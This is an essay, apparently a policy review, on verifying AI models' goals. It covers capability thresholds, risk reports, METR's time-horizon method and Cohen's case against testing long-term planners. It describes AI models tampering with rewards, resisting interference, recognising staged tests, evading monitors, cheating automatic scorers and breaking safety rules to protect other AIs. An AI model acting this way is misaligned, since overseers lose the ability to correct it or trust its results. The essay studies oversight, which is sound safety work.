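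The audit is identical in all three cases, but how much the developer learns from it depends on its estimate of the model's covert ability. If the audit waits for a capability threshold, weak elicitation makes it start late. If it doesn't wait, weak elicitation can make a clean result look more reassuring than it is. The second mistake is probably easier to correct, because the developer can reinterpret the evidence it has when it learns that its capability tests were too easy, but it can't recover observations it missed by starting late.

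The relevant ability, hiding things from people, is also narrower than long-horizon planning. A model might run a month-long project well but be caught whenever it tried to deceive someone, and a weaker planner might be good at keeping one small secret. Developers would need good tests of covert ability in particular. The elicitation gap could be larger for this ability than for planning, because ordinary work does little to draw it out.

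Supporters of universal assessment can accept this and still prefer their approach. They would audit every model and use the capability test to judge how much to trust the audit. An error in the test would then make them overconfident in the audit, but it wouldn't lead them to skip it. They can also develop methods that work even if the model is good at hiding its goals. Interpretability is the obvious candidate, but METR's review suggests that neither it nor anything else had yet allowed Anthropic to make its argument without relying on its models being weak.

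### Discretion in place of a trigger

Critics worry that periodic reports let a developer decide for itself what its findings require. An affirmative case would have had to show that the risks from misaligned goals were acceptable. Bowman and colleagues chose to call their document a risk report because it described the risk as they saw it and did not claim to meet a preset standard. In August, Anthropic could raise its risk rating from "very low" to "low" without triggering either of its two commitments to delay.

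Mowshowitz regrets the loss of if-then commitments. He expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He wants developers to follow their rules even when this seems pointless, because they will always be tempted to find excuses near a release. But he also expects companies to act on a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made what seem like good release decisions so far.

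According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the looser policy as necessary for flexibility. But a company is most tempted to use that flexibility when a delay would be expensive, which is also when a commitment matters most.

The main reply is that the old trigger also left a lot to discretion. Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed AI R&D-4, partly by subjective judgement. A schedule is harder to dispute, because anyone can see whether a company has published a report in the past six months without having to agree on what the model can do. METR (2026) also considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model at its public release.

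The reports have revealed information that a simple pass or fail would not have. Mowshowitz was sceptical of them at first but changed his mind after seeing how much Anthropic disclosed, some of it alarming. The pilot also led Anthropic to change how it trains models, after METR asked about their written reasoning. These benefits came from examining models that had not crossed the relevant threshold.

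But a schedule can also cause delays. The August report covered nothing after 15 July. If the next report appeared six months later, a model that staff began using on 16 July could wait about seven months for a published assessment. Anthropic avoided a long wait for Mythos Preview by publishing a separate update in April, the month it introduced the model. The August report also describes a review before internal use.

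Outside reviewers can limit a developer's discretion only as far as the developer lets them. In September, Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to employees'. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

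METR's later work partly supports both sides. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access, and METR's reviewers could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence missing. Readers therefore know METR's opinion but can't check much of the reasoning behind it. This is close to Cotra's complaint that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

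The reply on discretion is therefore more convincing about when to start examining a model than about what to do with the results. A developer could examine the model on a fixed schedule and attach binding actions to the findings. For instance, it could commit in advance to restricting the model's access to training code and safety research once it can no longer show that the model's covert abilities are weak. This commitment would bring back a capability threshold and the problem of weak elicitation, but the developer would already have evidence about the model's goals when the threshold applied.

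## The case that no test is enough for strong long-term planners

The approaches described so far all rely on tests of what a model can do, what it would do, or both. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued in *Science* in 2024 that no such test can be both safe and informative for long-term planners. They concluded that developers shouldn't build the strongest of these systems until someone finds another way to show they're safe.

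They call these systems long-term planning agents. On the Center for AI Policy podcast that September, Cohen described such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as possible over a long period. Cohen thinks some long-term planners would be harmless or even "magnificent", but that nobody understands how to make that kind.

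### Why a planner might resist interference

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives the reasoning. Suppose people send an agent a large reward whenever they are satisfied with its work, and leave it to infer what the reward depends on. The reward might depend on their satisfaction, or only on the signal, such as a number stored in a computer's memory. Both explanations fit everything the agent has observed, because the signal has always come with the satisfaction. The agent can learn more by changing the signal itself. If that works, it can have the maximum reward all the time without doing the work. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a real parallel from 1954, when researchers put electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains.

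People would stop an agent that did this, so it has a reason to prevent them from interfering. The chance of interference never reaches zero, and the agent can always lower it slightly by taking more resources.

Cohen lists the assumptions behind this conclusion. The agent must form hypotheses at least as well as people do, and gather information when doing so is worthwhile. It must not rule out in advance that interfering with its reward would benefit it, and experimenting must not set it back much. It must also be possible for the agent to defeat the people who would stop it. Cohen doesn't claim that companies are likely to build an agent that meets all these conditions.

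A made-up example shows why the length of the horizon matters. An agent earns 0.8 units of reward a day by doing honest work. Seizing control of its reward would take 30 days, during which it would earn nothing, and would then bring in 1 unit a day. If the attempt fails, people shut the agent down and it gets nothing. With a chance of success *p* and a horizon of *H* days, the attempt pays if

p × (H − 30) > 0.8 × H.

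With a 90% chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile only if the horizon is longer than 270 days, and at 80% or below it is never worthwhile. So an agent whose aim never changed could behave well for years while it was weak, then stop behaving well when it became strong enough to succeed.

Cohen has also proposed removing the incentive by shortening the agent's planning horizon. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and is trained to maximise only the reward it receives before the current episode ends. The episode ends before the door opens, so the agent has nothing to gain from influencing the outside world. Cohen admits this would be inconvenient for many commercial uses.

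### The dilemma for testers

To find out whether an agent would escape human control, a tester has to give it an opportunity. If the opportunity is real, the agent might take it and succeed. If it is staged, an agent that recognises this can behave well until the test is over. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* also describes this possibility. Cohen expects staged tests to work for a while. Researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that a method works on the best agents of the day and still learn nothing about the first agent to recognise that its test is staged.

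A harmful agent could pass a test without recognising it. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that an agent could act harmlessly until a preset date, by which time it would be in use. An agent could also behave differently during a test without reasoning about it in any human sense. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars had software that cut emissions during official tests.

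That paper is less pessimistic about testing, however. It predicts that tests that ignore strategic behaviour will become uninformative, but argues that game theory can help people scrutinise the reasoning behind better ones. For instance, suppose 1 in 100 opportunities to escape is real and a model can't tell which. The model gains 50 if it takes a real one and loses 1 if it takes a staged one. Taking an opportunity brings an expected gain of 0.5 and an expected loss of 0.99, so the model does better by behaving well every time, even when the opportunity is real. The tester learns nothing about the model's goals but still makes it safer. But a clue that raises the chance of a real opportunity from 1% to 2% is enough to make escape worthwhile.

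### Which systems the argument covers

The argument applies to long-term planners that might be able to escape human control and that nobody can validly test. It doesn't apply to weak planners or to agents whose training gives them no reason to plan beyond a short episode.

Cohen would also exempt systems that purely imitate people. Predicting what a person would write may take more intelligence than people have, but the output is only about as good at achieving a goal as the person's own text would be. Retraining might let the system use that extra ability, but it would then no longer be a pure imitator.

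This exemption looks weaker than it did in 2024. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system trained to imitate people can absorb their goals, including self-preservation, and could surpass any one person by combining many people's knowledge, using software tools and running as many copies at once. Cohen's two positions are hard to reconcile fully, and the later one implies that a regulator should at least examine a powerful imitator closely before exempting it.

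### A ban triggered by resources

The proposed remedy is to ban development. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, quotes the proposal that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents). Governments would also strictly control the resources needed to build them. In an earlier University of Oxford article about the 2022 paper, Cohen asked whether laws could stop anyone from deploying such agents. Banning development instead makes sense if testing a finished agent is itself dangerous.

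A regulator would list the abilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimate the resources and training methods that could produce them. Any long-term planner built with those resources and methods would count as dangerously capable, even if it had never shown the abilities on the list. Because this classification doesn't depend on test scores, a badly built test couldn't delay it.

The most obvious resource to measure is computing power, which a developer can estimate before training starts. A common rule of thumb, cited by Osogami, multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this gives

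6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", but this triggers duties such as documentation, not a ban. According to Osogami, the *Science* paper doesn't specify how much computing should count as dangerous. On the podcast, Cohen suggested that the safe limit might be 10 to the power of twenty-something or thirty-something, and called using a compute limit crude. Those two figures could differ by a factor of billions, so the proposal needs much better estimates before it could become law.

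### How well the argument fits today's models

In 2024, Cohen called language models an "unholy hybrid" because they were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones, and got most of their strength from imitating human text. Developers have since trained them much more heavily on long tasks. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio describes reinforcement learning for reasoning, using software tools, and behaving in ways that human raters approve of. He says the finished model keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. By this account, today's agents fit the definition of a long-term planner much better than the chatbots of 2024 did.

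It is less clear that they are trying to maximise reward, because a model trained with rewards need not value reward itself. A person can predict that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it because it would change what they care about. Cohen accepts that many people would turn down a machine that gave them any experience they wanted, and says nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. He still expects training to favour agents that are open-minded about where reward comes from, because such agents should get more reward in a complicated world.

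The experiment on OpenAI's o3 gives him some support, since later checkpoints followed the grader's supposed wishes much more closely. But breaking a promise to please a grader falls far short of seizing control of the grader. Bengio and his co-authors reported in 2025 that frontier models showed weak forms of reward tampering, though only in scenarios designed for the purpose.

Some misbehaviour may have a different cause. *AI Safety* (2026) discusses "peer preservation", in which a model breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems. This seems an irrational way to complete the user's task, and the paper suggests that the model may be imitating human drives. Such cases are worrying, but they are poor evidence for the reward argument.

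The incidents of 2026 partly support the claim about testing. The break-ins by OpenAI and Claude models described earlier show that tests can be unsafe. But AISI's exercise with Claude Mythos 5 was also informative, because it exposed serious misbehaviour. Testers still seem able to learn a lot by watching today's models. Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether newer models had improved or had recognised the test, which suggests that this may not last.

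METR judged that agents inside the leading companies couldn't yet make a rogue deployment highly robust. If METR is right, those agents are not yet capable enough for the *Science* proposal to ban them.

### Would a resource limit work?

Training compute is a poor guide to some of the systems the proposal is most concerned with. Osogami notes that much of an agent's planning ability can come from computing it does after training, for example by searching through many possible plans. An agent can also learn to do in one step what once took a long search, which makes it harder to separate training from use. Adding a limit on computing during use wouldn't fully solve this, because several copies can share the work and one run can reuse the results of another.

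A fixed limit also goes out of date. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a model that needs 9 × 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁶ in two years. To keep the same level of ability out of reach, a regulator would have to divide the limit by three each year. Errors in this schedule would cause delays much like those from weak elicitation, although developers couldn't cause them by running a poor test.

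Osogami would limit how many actions an agent can take before a person has to step in. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, a maximum length for autonomous sequences and evidence that shorter sequences were safe. In the simplest version, an agent may take *T* steps in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 steps carry very low risk. This limits what an agent can do regardless of how its developer trained it. But the evidence for raising the limit comes from watching the agent, and an agent that is waiting for a longer sequence to misbehave would act safely in shorter ones, which would supply the evidence needed to raise the limit. Osogami presents the idea as a baseline and leaves open how to handle agents that work together by chance.

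*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) instead proposes mandatory tests before deployment, tied to standard levels of agency, with different limits for different domains. This seems workable for agents that testers can safely provoke, but the *Science* paper denies that testers can safely provoke the strongest planners.

### Looking inside, and the cost of waiting

Interpretability could resolve this dilemma by letting auditors read a model's goals from its internal workings, without offering it a chance to escape. Cohen says the rules should loosen once better science makes it possible to be confident that a long-term planner is safe, so the disagreement is partly about timing. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that current methods may detect deception but can't certify that there is none. They add that trying to catch deception without removing its causes could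 select for models that are better at hiding it.

The biggest drawback of a ban is the benefits it would give up. The same paper cites an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion in present value. Cohen accepts that a ban would stop some harmless systems and hopes that research will narrow the ban, but he doesn't think society can wait for a precise boundary. The ban would also need other countries to take part, through treaties or restrictions on their access to hardware. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible", which helps explain why he has worked so hard on an alternative that companies might want to use.

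### Predicting without acting

Bengio's alternative is Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and doesn't pursue goals. The 2025 paper proposing it argues that an AI poses a serious risk of loss of control only if it has intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, drop the goals and have very limited ways to act. It could help scientists choose experiments, or check the actions of a separate agent. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and a surrounding program would block the patch if the risk was too high.

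*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train the predictor. Most of its training text would be recorded as claims that someone made, so that the predictor learns to explain the claims instead of repeating them. The training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, presents this as a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

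The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training directly pushes it to do so. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 such errors, each with a 10% chance. The chance of all 20 is 1 in 10²⁰ if the errors are independent, but it could be as high as 10% if they all have the same cause. The proof therefore depends heavily on training not giving the errors a common cause.

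This would move much of the burden of proof from the model's behaviour to its training, which is an advantage if the model might recognise tests. But the paper gives only requirements, not a finished algorithm, for turning ordinary text into the records the method needs. It also excludes misuse and mistakes caused by missing data. And a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers, so Scientist AI would not remove the need for rules about long-term planners.

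### What would change minds

Cohen's position would be much harder to defend if auditors could reliably find hidden goals in models that knew they were being audited. A convincing trial would train model organisms to conceal a goal and require auditors to find it from the models' internals. The method would also have to keep working as the models got stronger, since Cohen's main worry is a technique that works for a while and then suddenly fails.

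Opponents of a ban would have more reason to reconsider if models behaved well in staged tests but badly when similar opportunities came up in real use. Repeating the o3 experiment on many more tasks would also help test the disputed premise about reward. That premise would look much stronger if models kept becoming more reward-seeking the longer developers trained them on long tasks. If the effect levelled off or appeared only in coding, a ban on all strong long-term planners would be harder to justify.

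## Whether planning tests measure the ability that matters

To pursue a hidden goal, a model would have to carry out a long plan, repair it when something goes wrong, and avoid getting caught. Planning tests mostly cover the first two abilities, using software tasks that don't call for deception. The best-known test estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. Time horizons track the general pace of progress well but are much less precise for a single model, which is where a threshold needs precision. There is also little evidence so far on whether they predict how well a model could hide a plan.

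### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method with 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

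Skilled people made timed attempts at most of the tasks. METR defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timings. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and METR scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

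The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of length, going from 1 hour to 2 changes the exponent by the same amount as going from 10 hours to 20. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

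For an 80% chance of success, the part multiplied by *β* has to be large enough that *β* × (log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln 4, or about 1.39. With a slope of 0.7 per doubling, log₂ h − log₂ t is 1.39 ÷ 0.7, or about 2. The task must therefore be two halvings shorter:

80% horizon ≈ h ÷ 2² = h ÷ 4

A model with this slope and a 50% horizon of 8 hours would complete about 80% of 2-hour tasks, 67% of 4-hour tasks, 33% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

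Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the 80% horizon at about a quarter of the 50% horizon. But the gap varies between models. Figures in a March note by METR (2026) imply that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon about ten times shorter, at roughly 1 hour 10 minutes.

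The success rate that matters depends on the harm. If a model can retry an exploit many times, its 20% horizon may be the relevant one. A secret plan that one mistake could expose would need a success rate far above 80%, and nobody can measure horizons at such high rates with the current tasks. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

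### A reliable trend and an unreliable level

These are METR's estimates for four models, as of early 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (original version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The first three come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the set to 228 tasks, and the last from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*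 (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Progress has sped up. The original paper found that time horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. *Time Horizon 1.1* found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. These trends are more trustworthy than the individual horizons because errors tend to affect all the models together. If METR picks tasks that are unusually hard for AI, every model's horizon falls, but the rate of growth stays about the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human timings in several ways and found that doubling times changed by at most 10%, while the horizons themselves changed much more.

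The trend hides some unevenness. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A threshold depends on the level of capability, which the method measures worst. If a developer relied on the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 and the true figure was 66 hours, the top of the interval, the estimate would be too low by about 2.5 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the developer would start goal verification about nine months late.

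METR's March note tested how far its own analysis could be responsible. A mistake in the curve-fitting had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, and correcting it lowered them by up to 20%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public AI research tasks. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.)

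The method can even lower a model's horizon when the model passes more tasks. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happens because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR concluded that most reasonable changes to the analysis lower recent models' 50% horizons but leave them inside the confidence intervals, and that the choice of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty.

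### How a test can make a model look weaker

The most important problem for a threshold is the limit on task length. None of the tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* takes a person more than 30 hours. Only 31 take 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. Once a model passes nearly every task, the test is saturated and can no longer measure improvement. In March 2026, Cotra described the benchmark behind METR's time horizons as nearly saturated. Soon afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, according to Anthropic's own tests, cited in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. METR's tasks could not have distinguished such a model from one with a somewhat shorter horizon.

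Strict scoring also hides ability. On tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. For its eight-hour research tasks, the mark was the average score of people who had worked for 7 to 9 hours. A model that works sensibly throughout and finishes just below the mark scores zero, the same as a model that never starts. Pass-or-fail scoring is reasonable for comparing models with people, but a safety tester would want to know that the first model came close.

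Unfamiliar tools can have a similar effect. When METR moved its tests to different software, o3's horizon on the original tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Most of these changes could be due to chance, but o3 scored significantly better with the old software. The difference is much larger when a test depends on a skill unrelated to planning. In a January note, METR reported that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models are poor at perceiving what is on screen. A planning test that requires a model to click through websites may therefore mostly measure how well it reads them.

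Limits on time or tokens can make a model fail a task it has nearly finished. If a model needs 600 actions to complete a week-long task and the test stops it at 500, it will fail every time, even if its plan is working. Testers couldn't tell from the score alone that a slightly higher limit might let it succeed on most attempts, but they can catch this by checking whether the model was still making progress when its run ended.

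Some tasks are broken. In preparing *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. Even a few impossible tasks can keep a model below a threshold it would otherwise pass. If 10% of the week-long tasks can't be solved, a model that succeeds on 55% of the working ones will score 49.5%, below a 50% threshold.

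METR may also understate how long tasks take people, because it uses only the times from successful attempts. On the longer tasks in the original paper, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. If someone gives up after eight hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than eight hours, but METR excludes failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler found that including them would raise models' horizons by 28–47%.

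### How a test can make a model look stronger

Most of METR's tasks come with a stated goal, all the necessary materials, and an answer that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as changing conditions and limited resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But they found no sign that progress was slower on the messier tasks, so messiness may delay an ability without preventing it.

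METR adds in its January note that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. It also notes that developers can train models on any task that can be scored automatically. Models therefore get a lot of practice at the kind of work that is easiest to test, and a tester who wants a more realistic task has to build a better training environment than developers do.

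METR's measure of task length also depends on who is timed. In a small experiment on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the software's maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 40 hours might take an insider 2 to 8 hours. The insider is the better comparison for a model with a hidden goal at an AI company, because the people who might catch it know the company's systems well.

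The recorded lengths of the longest tasks are probably too high as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Some tasks end up in the longest group because their lengths were overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR is very uncertain about the size of the effect.

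Automatic scoring also rewards cheating unless someone checks the transcripts. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have completed them. Some apparently successful runs on long tasks were cheating. Suppose a model passes 24 of 40 week-long tasks but cheated on 6 of those 24. Removing the 6 lowers its score from 60% to 45%, below a 50% threshold, but it would be wrong to delay verifying the model's goals on that basis. Finding and exploiting a flaw in the scoring program takes some skill, and a model that does this against its instructions gives the developer a reason to examine its goals straight away.

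Data from real work suggest that scores on tidy tasks considerably overstate models' abilities. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style estimates with the time horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam extrapolated these estimates from another index of AI capabilities, so the conversion could account for some of the difference. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

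If hidden plans are messier than software tasks, models would tend to cross a threshold based on time horizons too early, which is the safer mistake. But nobody knows how large this unplanned safety margin is, and it could shrink without any change in the test, because developers have strong commercial reasons to make models better at messy work.

### Is a long task a test of planning?

A task can take a long time without requiring much planning. Rewriting a large program in another language might take a person weeks, but much of the work is made up of similar pieces that the model can check as it goes. Investigating why a research project keeps failing might take only two days but require several changes of strategy. Time horizons measure difficulty by how long a task takes a person, so the first task counts as much harder.

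Kwa and colleagues examined the causes of failure in a random sample of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later o1 model. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, compared with 2 for o1. This is real progress in correcting errors, an essential part of long-horizon planning. But poor planning or a poor choice of tools accounted for only 4 of GPT-4's failures and 6 of o1's. The most common problem for o1 was giving up too soon, in 16 runs. A later model could therefore have a much longer horizon because it gives up less often, even if its plans are no better.

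The horizon still matters, because persistence would help a model pursue a hidden goal. But two models with the same horizon could differ a lot in how well they choose a strategy. METR's spring report found that the leading agents of early 2026 could do days or weeks of work when progress was easy to check, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries.

### What replaces saturated tests

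METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks test something closer to the judgement a model would need to run a project without feedback, but their scores depend on human opinion and are harder for outsiders to reproduce.

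Another option is to measure how much a model helps a person. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Such a test is harder to saturate, because a better model can keep making the script faster. Its weakness for goal verification is that a person supplies some of the planning. A model might therefore speed up research greatly without being able to run a project alone. It might also be able to run one alone but add little to an expert's work.

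A developer can also ask the people who use the model every day. They see it handle messy projects that no benchmark covers, and they can judge things that are hard to score automatically. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, after the model had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests.

### The survey of 16 Anthropic staff

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The most important question was whether the model could directly replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

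Five employees first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then stated in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

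METR dropped this objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still makes several criticisms of the survey itself:

- The lowest answer covers everything from 0% to just under 50%. If all 15 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, the published result would have been the same as if they had all thought there was a 1% chance.
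- The wording may have encouraged low answers. The survey told staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and a table heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers suggested a higher risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.
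- METR's experiments on software developers' productivity made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. It was especially doubtful that they could judge the most a model could do with better elicitation when they hadn't spent much time with it.
- Sixteen people is a small sample.

The one-sided follow-up is a problem even if nobody felt pressured. If some of the five had imagined a threshold that was too easy, some of the other eleven may have imagined one that was too hard, and Anthropic would have found only the first kind of misunderstanding.

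METR also questioned the argument built on the survey. AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, for example if models ran every experiment while people chose the overall direction. And Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator of automation in other dangerous fields without explicitly arguing that AI research would be automated first.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any of the relevant fields. Anthropic also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and data on how staff used it, which METR found meaningful but insufficient.

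METR's agreement is therefore good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it does little to support using the survey to apply a threshold. Months of public use can show that a model was weaker than feared, but a developer doesn't have this evidence when it must decide whether to examine the model's goals before release. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an answer option for chances below 1% or letting staff give any percentage. It also suggested tracking earlier signs of progress, such as the efficiency of algorithms. Anthropic had said in the February report that it hoped to develop new ways to assess research ability as the existing ones saturated.

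### From long plans to hidden plans

None of these methods directly tests whether a model can pursue a goal that the people around it would oppose. The closest tests measure stealth, and they are still small. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of the four stealth challenges that Google reported. A model with a 50% chance on each of four such challenges would solve one or none about 31% of the time, so this result can't rule out substantial ability.

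METR has begun to link stealth to time horizons. In one set of experiments, agents worked on an ordinary software task while secretly attempting another, and a second model tried to catch them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that models with longer horizons were better both at evading these monitors and at monitoring. This supports using planning tests as a rough warning, but it only weakly supports any particular threshold. Newer models are better at most things, so horizons would probably also correlate with skill at chess problems or tax law.

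A stronger study would measure a "covert horizon", the length of secret task that a model completes half the time without being caught by a given set of monitors. Testers would tell the models to hide the work, since the aim is to measure ability, and would compare the results with the same models' ordinary horizons. Suppose that for a dozen models from different developers, the ordinary horizon was always 15 to 25 times the covert one. A developer worried about 8-hour secret projects could then start goal verification before the ordinary horizon reached 15 × 8 = 120 hours. If the ratio ranged from 5 to 100, a model capable of 8-hour secret projects could have an ordinary horizon anywhere from 40 to 800 hours, and the planning test would be close to useless as a trigger.

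The sample should include models with similar ordinary horizons but different training, to separate planning from general progress. Researchers should also use new models' planning scores to predict their results on the secret tasks before running those tasks. The monitors should include people who investigate and change their methods, because a model that can evade a fixed monitor may not get past someone who has become suspicious.

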